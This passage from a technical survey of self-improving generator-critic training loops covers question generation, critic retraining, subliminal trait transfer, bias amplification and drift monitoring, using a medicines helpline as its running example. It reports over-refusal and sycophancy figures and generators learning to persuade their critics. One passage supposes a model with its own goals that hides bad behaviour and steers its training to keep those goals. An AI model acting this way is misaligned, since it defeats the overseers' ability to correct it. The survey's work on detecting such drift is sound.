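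The penalty also measures overlap in wording, so the prompt writer can reword an old question to avoid it. Three of the generated questions asked, in different words, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels together. Other questions kept the same structure and changed the numbers, or turned a standard counting problem into a story about painting houses.

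R-Diverse changes how the loop measures similarity. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program, replacing names such as "apples" with neutral variables. Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that the loop can compare methods of solution rather than wording. The loop keeps these lists from all earlier rounds and adds a second penalty:

$$\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-0.5)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,\bar m-0.25)$$

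Here $m$ is the new question's similarity to the closest earlier question, and $\bar m$ is its average similarity to all earlier questions. If $m$ is 0.9 and $\bar m$ is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, which cancels half the largest possible reward for difficulty. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the generator's training set, to keep it from losing earlier skills.

With these changes, the smaller model's average rose in all five rounds and reached 52.6. It reached only 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5 without the comparison of methods. The share of duplicates found by GPT-4o also fell over time, from 59% to 53%.

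Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came in the first round, and each later round added about one point or less. Such small gains are hard to separate from noise, since one of the seven tests in the average swung between 2% and 16% from round to round.

Five rounds may also be too few to show that R-Diverse avoids a decline. The loop in *Learning What to Practice* keeps a memory of why the generator made its mistakes and uses it to guide new questions. Its average rose for five rounds to 72.3, then fell to 72.0 and 71.4 over the next two rounds. Without the memory, the average peaked at 69.5 in round three and fell to 68.0 by round seven. The memory also raised the accuracy of the majority answers on the same round-five questions from 65% to 72%.

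Another option is to keep the prompt writer's weights fixed, as in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), where the loop adjusts its targets to suit the latest generator. This avoids rewarding a prompt writer for clever repetition, but the labels still come from the generator's answers.

### A few thousand human questions

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes R-Few, a version of R-Zero that shows the prompt writer between zero and five human-written examples each time it writes a question. The generator also trains on these examples, with extra weight. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% of 232,000 questions taken from the web, or about 2,300 or 11,600 questions.

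The R-Few team also tracked how R-Zero's questions changed during training. A measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer texts tend to contain more different word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, which the researchers attribute mainly to their length. A builder who tracked only variety and difficulty would have thought the loop was recovering. With R-Few, length and variety stayed steady while difficulty still rose.

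| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 56.7 |
| A separate model trained on all 232,000 questions | 56.0 |

The smaller, four-billion-parameter model still benefited from much more human data. Its best result with R-Few was 50.7, compared with 54.3 for the model trained on all the human data.

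The scores do not show which use of the human questions mattered more. The prompt writer used the questions as examples to imitate, but they also gave the generator thousands of questions whose answers did not depend on its own vote. The steadier length and variety are better evidence than the scores that the examples improved the prompt writer.

People can also steer training by choosing the examples. When the researchers drew the examples from one subject, the model usually improved most in that subject. The medicines company could use real questions from its helpline as examples, leaving out the old answers that break its policy.

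### Retraining the critic without its own verdicts

In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues reward the prompt writer for tasks on which the generator scores badly, with penalties for repetition and faulty formatting. The loop keeps the tasks on which the generator's scores vary most, and the generator trains to raise its scores on them. The critic then learns from pairs of answers whose order the researchers have fixed in advance:

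- The generator's answer ranks above the prompt writer's answer to the same task, because only the generator has trained to answer well.
- A combined answer ranks above the generator's ordinary answer. To make it, the prompt writer splits the task into three to five parts, the generator answers each part, and the prompt writer puts the results together.

The critic trains on these pairs with the same loss as Constitutional AI's preference model, treating the fixed order as certain. Its own judgments never determine which answer ranks higher, so it can't reinforce its own generous scoring the way Meta-Rewarding's judge did.

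The fixed order can still be wrong. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, it preferred the generator's answer to the prompt writer's 88% of the time in round one and about 66% of the time later. It preferred the combined answer only 21% of the time in round one, but more than half the time from round four and 70% to 80% of the time later on. Because the critic trained on equal numbers of each kind of comparison, only about 55% of its first-round labels were correct by Opus's judgments, little better than chance.

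Even so, the four-billion-parameter generator improved for ten rounds:

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero, at its best | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen critic | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a retrained critic | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen critic accounts for about 80% of J-Zero's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Since that critic had learned from outside preference data, much of the improvement came from information available before the loop began. Retraining the critic mattered mainly after round three, when gains with the frozen critic levelled off.

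The critic's average on RM-Bench, a separate test of picking the better of two answers, also rose, from 92.61 to 93.95. Most of the gain came from hard pairs, in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one. Accuracy on those rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. The critic seems to have become less influenced by style, whereas Meta-Rewarding's judge had begun to score more generously. However, RM-Bench uses a fixed set of answers, so it does not test for the false approvals Zhou reported, which arose when a generator trained against its critic.

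J-Zero's results were less impressive with a three-billion-parameter Llama model as generator, where the overall average rose only from 30.6 to 31.7. The researchers also used the benchmarks to decide when to stop each method, so the final scores are not held-out results.

If the prompt writer for the medicines model splits the ibuprofen question into blood pressure, kidneys, asthma, pregnancy and alcohol, the combined answer will look like C, with its long list of warnings. The training pairs would then teach the critic that C is better than a short answer. J-Zero tells the prompt writer to choose only essential parts and avoid needless length, but somebody would still have to check its choices.

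### Using failures to choose new data

Yang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Know*, update the plan for new data rather than the critic. Their system, EvoSyn, trains agents that use software tools, for example to change a flight booking. The plan lists features a task can have, such as the customer's goal or the rules that apply, and sets a budget for each combination. Several language models turn the plan into tasks, a teacher model attempts them, and a verifier keeps the attempts that succeed.

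After each round, the new agent takes a diagnostic test. If it fails on a kind of task already on the list, EvoSyn makes more of that kind. If the failures have a cause that isn't on the list, EvoSyn adds that cause. For instance, an agent that keeps failing at refunds may be bad at arithmetic, in which case more refund tasks with easy sums would not help much.

With training data produced by Claude Opus 4.5, EvoSyn raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent's task success rate from 70.9% after the first round to 77.8% after the last. The best competing data-generation method scored 13.3 points lower on average. EvoSyn has unusually strong outside help, because the software environment determines whether a task succeeded and the agent learns from a teacher's attempts. EvoSyn also uses its diagnostic test to guide the training data, so a held-out check would require a different test.

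### Does outside information explain which loops last?

The loops differ greatly in how much they receive from outside:

| Loop | Source of the training signal | Other outside help | Result over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | The model's own scores | Human answers and rankings, a fixed prompt writer, Claude 2 | Still improving after two self-trained rounds |
| Meta-Rewarding | The model's own scores | Human rankings, a pool of prompts | Still improving at round four, with judge training stopped after two |
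| R-Zero | Majority vote | None | Peaks at round two or three, then declines |
| R-Diverse | Majority vote | Models that compare questions | Still improving at round five |
| R-Few | Majority vote and human data | 2,300 to 11,600 human questions | Levels off later than R-Zero |
| J-Zero | A retrained reward model | Preference data behind that model | Still improving at round ten |
| EvoSyn | The software environment | A teacher model | Better after the last round than the first |

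R-Zero receives the least and is the only loop in the table with a reported decline. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) fits this pattern. It has a fixed teacher that writes new problems based on the generator's failures, and in Li and colleagues' comparison it scored 56.1 in mathematics with the larger model, ahead of R-Zero's 54.7. This pattern is tentative, because most of the runs ended before any decline could appear. The number of rounds is also a poor measure for comparing these loops, since R-Diverse trains its generator for 15 steps per round, while R-Few trains for 10 steps with batches four times as large.

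Comparisons within a single study are more useful, and they show that outside information is only part of the explanation. Both versions of J-Zero began with the same reward model, but one stopped improving after about three rounds and the other continued to improve up to round ten. R-Diverse adds only a better way to recognise old questions, with no new information about which answers are correct, and this was enough to prevent R-Zero's decline for at least five rounds. A loop seems to last until its questions, labels or critic stop providing useful differences. Builders can sometimes repair the part that failed without new human data.

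A loop that lasts longer can still drift from the written policy. A generator and critic that adapt to each other can settle on the wrong level of caution, and only the pharmacists' verdicts correct this. The medicines company should therefore retrain its critic on pharmacists' rulings about the newest answers. Meta-Rewarding's rule of picking the answers whose scores vary most would help it choose which ones to send to the pharmacists. It should also send some at random, because a critic that has learned the generator's mistake will approve it every time, so the scores won't vary and the rule would not pick those answers.

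## Changes in values and style that the policy does not mention

A pharmacist who checks the medicines model's answers for caution may not notice that they now flatter the user or call every nurse "she". None of the company's three rules covers these traits, but the loop can still change them because the model is trained to imitate whole texts.

### How an unscored trait spreads

Suppose half of the candidate answers include a useful caveat, and the critic accepts exactly those. Of the answers with a caveat, 30% open by praising the question, compared with 10% of the others. Such praise appears in 20% of the candidates but 30% of the training set, even though praise was not a criterion for acceptance.

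Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, give the general formula. Let $a_i$ be 1 if candidate $i$ has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the candidate's share of the training set. With $N$ candidates, selection changes the trait's frequency by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_i-\frac1N\right)a_i$$

The sum is zero only if selection and the trait are uncorrelated.

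In the ideal case, a trait that merely accompanies good answers soon stops spreading. After one round, every answer has a caveat, so the critic accepts them all and praise stays at 30%. But if the critic favors answers with praise, the trait keeps spreading. Suppose answers that open with praise are 1.2 times as likely as others to enter the training set. Their share would then rise from 5% to 25% after ten rounds and 67% after twenty. The company could not distinguish the two cases from the first round alone.

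A critic built from the same model as the generator often shares the generator's habits, which makes it more likely to have such a preference. A trait can also pass between related models through text that seems unrelated to the trait.

### Selecting for quality

Zeng and colleagues measured these side effects by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different subsets of a pool of about 300,000 instructions and responses. Each selection method kept 10% of the text, and the training was otherwise the same. One method chose at random, while others favoured responses that were hardest for the model to predict, responses with the best quality scores, or a wide range of topics.

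| Selection | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average length (tokens) | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| Hardest to predict | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| Best quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Varied topics | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |
| Best quality, traits balanced | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2% |

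The "hardest to predict" and "best quality" models scored less than a point apart on tasks, but the "best quality" model refused 8 percentage points more of the harmful requests. It also refused more harmless requests, so its higher refusal rate was only partly an improvement.

The selected texts explain much of this. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the "best quality" set as in the pool. Answers that agreed with the user's premise were most over-represented in the "hardest to predict" set, at 1.31 times their share of the pool, and the model trained on that set made the most sycophancy errors. Refusal phrases were also 1.25 times as common in that set, yet the same model refused fewer harmful requests than the one trained on randomly selected texts. Counting traits in the training data is therefore useful for spotting possible changes in a model's behavior, but it doesn't reliably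 predict them.

Stricter selection had larger side effects. On the researchers' combined measure of behavioural change, quality selection scored 0.52 when it kept 1% of the pool and 0.25 when it kept 25%. The separate rates are easier to trust than this measure, because a score below 1 would, by definition, mean that no behaviour changed by more than the usual variation between random runs.

The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. It subtracts a penalty from the quality score of the selected set:

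$$\rho\,\big\|\bar a_{\text{selected}}-\bar a_{\text{pool}}\big\|^2$$

Here $\bar a$ lists the average frequency of each trait and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowered task scores by 0.2 points and reduced the extra length from about 12% to 3%. Balancing only the topics left the answers about 11% longer. However, someone has to list the traits beforehand, and the method preserves any faults already in the pool. In a loop, the company should compare each training set with the original generator's answers. If it used the latest candidates as the pool instead, each round could add a small change that the penalty allowed.

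### What fine-tuning copies and preference training misses

The training method affects which traits the model picks up. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate everything in the selected answers, while preference training uses the differences between preferred and rejected answers.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models expressed during training. They asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive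 answers by 15 points. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views.

Ordinary preference data had less effect. Across the three topics with reported results, DPO changed the share of any stance by at most 13 points. The winning and losing answers differed mostly in style, seldom in opinion. The researchers then made pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. When the supportive answer always won, DPO raised support on immigration by about 53 points. When the opposing answer always won, the model moved only partway toward opposition, because it had rarely expressed that view before.

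For the medicines company, this suggests that DPO is less likely than fine-tuning to change opinions that the critic doesn't compare. DPO offers less protection against changes in style, because winning and losing responses often differ in style.

A bad habit can also survive preference training when both answers in a pair have it. This may have happened in *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025), which repeated Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than the original method used. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of its own revised answers, then used DPO on about 5,000 pairs in which GPT-4o had chosen the less harmful answer.

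| | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that succeeded | 71% | 42% | −41% |
| Conversation score, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 | −3% |
| Conversation score, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 | −19% |
| Conversation score, average | 6.05 | 5.46 | −10% |

Zhang describes the first row as a 40% gain in harmlessness and the average as a 9% loss in helpfulness. Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversations, which the average does not show.

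Some of the trained model's answers also broke down at the end, repeatedly thanking the user and offering more help. Zhang traced this to the self-written revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The principles neither asked for emojis nor discouraged them. If both answers in a pair end with the same repetition, the pair provides little signal for DPO to remove it.

Zhang did not remove the emojis and train again, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The suggestion that larger models avoid the problem has less support, because Zhang tested only one size. The larger models in the original Constitutional AI work also picked up stock phrases, though they did not break down in this way.

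The experiments by Zeng, Bhatia and Zhang each covered only one round of the process. They show that unscored traits change, but not whether the changes grow when the new model writes the next round's data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems to have no connection with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

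1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a list of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student model on those answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, even if the researchers have removed every explicit reference to the animal from the data.

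This is possible because the same weights produce the numbers and the opinions about animals. If $B$ measures the student's preference for cats, a small training step of size $\eta$ on text $y$ changes it by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta B\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$$

The product can be positive even if $y$ contains only numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's output moves the student in the teacher's direction if both started with the same weights. Training a model with different weights on the same numbers may have no effect on the trait, or may have the opposite effect.

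Early experiments supported this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. A Qwen model's rate of naming tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6% after it was trained on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for tigers. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student need not share their initial weights, training data, size or architecture. A shared starting model makes transfer more likely, so using an unrelated critic reduces the risk but does not remove it.

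In many generator-critic loops, the critic writes none of the training text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the critic's choices alone could pass on a trait. A neutral Qwen 2.5 model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a second copy, told that it loved a certain animal, acted as critic. The researchers measured how much that instruction raised the probability the critic assigned to each list. They treated the list with the largest increase as the winner and the one with the smallest as the loser.

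They trained one generator on these labels and another on the reversed labels, then repeated the process with the new generators. The table gives the difference between the two in their preference for the critic's animal, in points:

| Training | Animal | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Cat | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuning | Lion | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuning | Panda | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| DPO | Cat | 13.3 | 8.2 |
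| DPO | Lion | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| DPO | Panda | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The effect grew in the second round of fine-tuning and shrank in the second round of DPO. Two rounds are too few to show where either trend would end. The selection rule was also designed to isolate the hidden trait. In a more ordinary version, where the critic chose between two lists, the results were weak and often in the wrong direction.

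Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a more typical reward: the whole probability that the critic gave to a text. Their generators were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote only invented words or numbers. To a first approximation, one training step changes the trait by

$$\eta\sum_i A_i\,k_i$$

where $A_i$ is a text's score relative to its group, and $k_i$ is the effect that training on the text has on the trait. This resembles the formula for visible traits. It adds that scores can move a trait by favouring texts that affect it, even if nobody can see the trait in them.

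Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of generator, critic, type of text and pair of animals, and found clear transfer in 17. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. The animals that the generator actually named changed in only two combinations, possibly by chance. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the score that depended on the critic's favourite animal, the transfer disappeared.

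They also tested less harmless traits. A critic that preferred harsh answers, but scored only invented words, made a small Qwen model describe itself as slightly harsher. Six of the twelve tests of rude, harsh and persuasive manners showed a clear effect at the end of training, four towards the critic's preference and two away from it. The generator's choices shifted by at most about one percentage point. In the tests with animals, they found no clear transfer from critics of another model family or from larger models.

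A hidden preference in the critic is therefore a smaller worry for the medicines company than a visible one, such as favoring long answers. The risk is greatest when the generator and critic start from the same model, which is also the cheapest arrangement.

### Five rounds of biographies

The most direct evidence about repeated rounds comes from *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026). The researchers first trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, the researchers trained on those, and the process ran for five rounds without a critic. In some runs the model continued 30-token openings from human biographies, and in others it imitated three complete examples.

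To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose which of two professions a real biography described. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the differences into one gap, in percentage points. They also tracked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Training text | Start of each round | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
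|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before model-written text | – | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| Continued openings | Restart | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Continued openings | Latest weights | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Imitated examples | Restart | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3 |
| Imitated examples | Latest weights | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

In a control run, the researchers kept training the model on the human biographies. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, while the MMLU score still fell to 34.6. Repeated training on biographies therefore explains much of the lost knowledge, but the gap widened when the model trained on model-written text.

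The gap widened in the first round, when scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, had barely changed, so it was an earlier warning sign. Perplexity would have been misleading. In the run that continued human openings from the latest weights, it improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text. The improvement may only mean that the model's writing had become easier to predict.

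Some individual changes were large. In the same run, the model recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses at the start and 43 points less often at the end. But the figures also fluctuated. From round four to round five, the difference between men and women for fashion models went from 21 points in one direction to 24 in the other.

The evidence that bias appears is therefore stronger than the evidence that it keeps building. With restarts and human openings, nearly all of the increase came in round one. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly limits the damage, which was true when the model continued human openings. When the model imitated examples, however, the run that kept the latest weights ended with the smaller gap. By then it scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so a general loss of ability may have hidden its bias. Restarting clearly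 preserved more knowledge in both cases, but it could not remove bias that the training text carried into the next round.

The study had no critic, which limits the comparison with the medicines model, but it does show that feedback can strengthen a stereotype even if no score rewards it. A critic that judged only whether a biography was well written would not necessarily prevent this.

### Can a loop amplify a flaw or remove it?

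When a model helps to choose its own training data, a flaw it already has becomes more common if the critic accepts flawed texts more often than sound ones, and rarer if it accepts them less often. Rad and colleagues found this boundary for correct and incorrect answers, and it applies to each trait separately. Model-made feedback can therefore make existing flaws worse, which is one argument against it, but a well-aligned model could also use it to repeatedly clean its data and become better aligned.

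Suppose 20% of texts have a certain flaw. If the critic accepts 80% of flawed texts and 90% of sound ones, the share of flawed texts falls to 7% after ten rounds. If the acceptance rates are reversed, it rises to 45%. The same critic can therefore make insults less common and flattery more common.

A critic that fails to notice a flaw treats flawed and sound texts alike, which in theory leaves their proportions unchanged. The amplification argument therefore requires that the critic favour the flaw or something that accompanies it, or that training itself strengthen the flaw, as seems to have happened with the biographies. It also requires that no outside check correct the flaw.

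The problem would be more serious with a model that has its own goals and understands how it is being trained. Such a model could hide bad behaviour as a generator and, as a critic, favour texts that preserve its goals. Kim and Choi's results make part of this conceivable, because a critic's scores did pass on a preference. But the researchers had given the critic that preference, its effect was tiny, and it sometimes pushed the generator the wrong way, so the experiment offers little evidence that a model could steer a loop deliberately.

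Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, makes a hopeful case for repeatedly filtering pretraining data. A model trained on a large collection of documents scores each one against a constitution, and a filter removes those scored as harmful. A new model trains on the remaining documents and filters them again. Unlike a generator-critic loop, this process adds no model-written text, so it can't introduce errors through generation.

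Young proves that the process must stop, because a finite collection cannot shrink forever. At that point, the model accepts every document it trained on, but Young acknowledges that both the model and the data could be wrong. A model with too narrow a definition of "harmful" could accept a bad collection immediately.

If each pass removes a share $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, a share $(1-p)^n$ is left after $n$ passes. When $p$ is 80%, 1,000 harmful documents become 200, then 40, then 8. This assumes that the remaining documents are as easy to detect as those already removed. If the filter can never detect 100 of the original 1,000 but removes 80% of the others on each pass, the totals are 280, 136 and about 107, and more passes cannot bring the total below 100.

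Cleaner training data might make later models better filters, or might leave them too unfamiliar with harmful text to recognise it. Young thinks the first is more likely for obvious harm but has no experiments that test this.

Young also claims that the loss of useful material is limited by the number of documents that are both useful and harmful. As stated, this can't be right, since a filter that deleted the whole collection would remove every useful document. The proof ignores harmless documents that the filter rejects by mistake. If each pass wrongly removed 2% of the useful ones, about 18% would be gone after ten passes.

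There is some evidence for the first step. Geodesic Research pretrained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models and found that synthetic data about well-behaved AIs made them more aligned, and that the benefit lasted through later training. Data about misaligned AIs made them less aligned. Work by Kutasov and colleagues on constitutional documents and stories offers similar evidence. Neither result shows that a model improved in this way would choose better data for its successor, or that the successor would do the same for the next model.

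The gains may also be lost in later training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) that training on a constitution did not stop badly specified rewards from later teaching models to break its rules. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Young's proposal lets people read a sample of the remaining documents, which is much easier than inspecting a model's weights. They can find a bad document this way, but may miss harm that comes from many acceptable documents together. The medicines company has the same problem with its training answers. A pharmacist would have no reason to object to a single answer that opens with "Great question", and somebody would notice the change in style only by comparing hundreds of answers with those of the original generator.

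## Measuring drift and deciding when to stop

The medicines company needs to save the original generator so that it can compare later answers with the original's. It should also choose its other measurements before the first round, because a team that chooses them later will tend to look only where it already suspects a problem.

### Before the first round

The company needs five things:

1. Saved copies of the starting generator and the starting critic.
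2. A held-out check, here 400 questions drawn at random from the same pool as the training prompts. After each round the generator answers them, and pharmacists mark each answer acceptable or not. The loop never trains on these questions, and the critic never scores the answers.
3. A fixed set of 200 other prompts for measuring the critic's pass rate, variety, length and traits. With new prompts each time, the pass rate could change merely because the questions had become easier.
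4. A list of traits that the policy does not mention, such as praising the question, agreeing with a false premise or calling every nurse "she".
5. A few hundred existing answers with pharmacists' verdicts, for testing the critic.

Pharmacists can also become stricter or more lenient over the months. To detect this, the company can mix some of the starting generator's old answers, unlabelled, into each batch and see whether the pharmacists mark them differently.

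The held-out set has to be fairly large. Wahi froze one before the first iteration and released only its overall pass rate, not the failed cases, which is good practice. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out increase is a difference of two cases, which could easily be luck, though Wahi treats the similar increases as evidence of real improvement.

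### What to record after each round

The company first records the critic's pass rate on the fixed prompts, the pharmacists' pass rate on the held-out questions, and the judge-truth gap between them. It also records variety, average length, and the frequency of each trait, always sampling at the same temperature.

A critic may score too generously from the start, so a gap between its scores and the held-out result in round zero is not drift. The warning sign is a gap that grows while the held-out result stays flat or falls, as in Zhou's experiment with arithmetic problems.

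### Three ways to measure variety

The simplest measure is distinct-2, the word-pair ratio that Falahati and colleagues used. It takes almost no computing, but it measures only wording, so sixteen paraphrases of "ask your pharmacist" can score well. The ratio also tends to fall as answers get longer, because common word pairs recur, so *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also uses a version that adjusts for length.

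The Vendi score estimates how many truly different answers a set contains. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and a program calculates how similar every pair of lists is. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of the resulting table, scaled to add up to one, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score is 1 for sixteen identical answers, 16 for sixteen unrelated ones, and 2 for two unrelated groups of eight identical answers. The score depends on the embedding model, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out, so the company must use the same one in every round. The score also does not measure quality, so sixteen different wrong dosages would score high.

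A third measure counts only the distinct correct answers. For the medicines model, this means taking the answers that pharmacists accepted and grouping them by the advice they give. This measure is the most useful of the three and the most expensive, and someone has to decide when two answers give the same advice.

All three can miss the loss of something rare. Suppose half the answers suggest paracetamol, 49% refer the user to a pharmacist and 1% warn about low-dose aspirin. If these are three unrelated groups, the Vendi score is 2.10. When the aspirin warning disappears, the score falls only to 2.00. The company should therefore put important rare warnings on its list of traits and count them directly. With sixteen answers to each of the 200 prompts, a warning that occurs in 1% of answers would appear about 32 times.

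Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, show how much the choice of measure matters. They ran R-Zero, the loop that learns from majority votes, for 15 rounds with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on 500 held-out mathematics problems:

| Round | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
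| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round four and then declined. Two measures of variety in wording fluctuated throughout and did not clearly predict the decline, while the number of different correct solutions fell by almost half.

The researchers also propose a warning signal that needs no answer key. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's data and test how well it predicts the next round's. If $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average prediction loss, the signal is

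$$C_t=\bar\ell(\text{data from round }t)-\bar\ell(\text{data from round }t-1)$$

A value near zero suggests that the new round contains little that the previous one did not. In the run above, the signal reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. This was within a percentage point of the accuracy from the best possible choice of round.

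However, the signal measures novelty rather than quality, so a generator that kept finding new ways to persuade its critic would keep it positive. With a perfectly fitted small model, $C_t$ equals the divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, so data that changed a lot while becoming narrower could also score near zero. The company can use the signal as a reason to look more closely, but not as a replacement for the pharmacists.

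### A control trained on real data

Further training can change a model even when the data are good. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, separated this effect from that of model-written text by training two lines of models from the same start. In each of five rounds, one line trained on about five million tokens written by its own previous model. The other trained for equally long on new real text. For any measure $m$ on which higher is better, the damage in round $t$ is

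$$m(\text{real-data model}_t)-m(\text{synthetic-data model}_t)$$

For measures such as perplexity, where lower is better, the sign is reversed.

By round five, the synthetic line's perplexity on unseen real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B. Comparing with the starting model instead would have overstated the damage to Pythia, at about 2.8 times, because its control had also worsened, from 23.2 to roughly 30. The same comparison would have understated the damage to Gemma, because its control had improved.

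The researchers also examined the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders, tools that break this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An autoencoder trained on the starting model described the synthetic line less accurately with successive rounds. In Gemma, the loss of accuracy was small in an early layer and largest in a late one. Retraining the autoencoder mostly restored its accuracy, but in Pythia, information that a single feature had captured was spread over many. Gemma showed no consistent change of this kind. A company that monitors its generator through such features would need to retrain the autoencoder and then check that each feature still means what it did.

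The study used one training run per line, no critic and no mixture of real and synthetic text, so it can't be used to predict how much damage a generator-critic loop will do. Its design is still worth copying. The medicines company could train a control on new answers written by pharmacists, perhaps at a smaller scale to save money. A second control, trained on candidates chosen at random instead of by the critic, would show how much of the change comes from the critic.

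### Telling a changed critic from a changed generator

A rise in the pass rate can mean that the answers changed or that the critic did. The critic changes when the company retrains it, and it can also change without notice if another company runs the model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tests for this by having the current critic regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Because the answers never change, any lasting change in their scores must come from the critic.

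This method detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 test runs and never attributed the change to the system under evaluation. Li also tried a common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after each new score. That raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. A company that tests only once a round has a milder form of the same problem, because five independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

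The fixed answers would not have revealed the problem in Zhou's experiment, where new wrong answers became more convincing even to a frozen critic. *PromptOps* (2026) says more generally that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people when the cases it sees change. The company therefore needs pharmacists' verdicts on each round's new answers as well as on the fixed ones.

### Letting a sealed judge decide

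Recording a held-out result does little good if the critic still decides which model to keep. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, studied this decision in robots and self-driving cars rather than language models. They compared the judge inside each loop with a sealed judge, whose test conditions and scores the training process could not see. Each round had four steps:

1. Fix the sealed test and the rule for drawing its conditions.
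2. Train a new model using only the judge inside the loop.
3. Run the old and new models under the same sealed conditions until the difference is clear or the testing budget runs out.
4. Keep the new model if the test confirms that it is better. Otherwise, go back to the old one.

In one set of simulations, a robot arm had to put groceries in a basket, and a classifier judged from camera images whether it had succeeded. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of the robot's 196 failures. Some of these ended with the gripper still holding a can at the edge of the basket, which looked almost the same as success. A copy of the classifier frozen before the loop began also accepted the two failures that the researchers show. The weakness therefore existed before any retraining, and the robot had learned a behaviour that exposed it.

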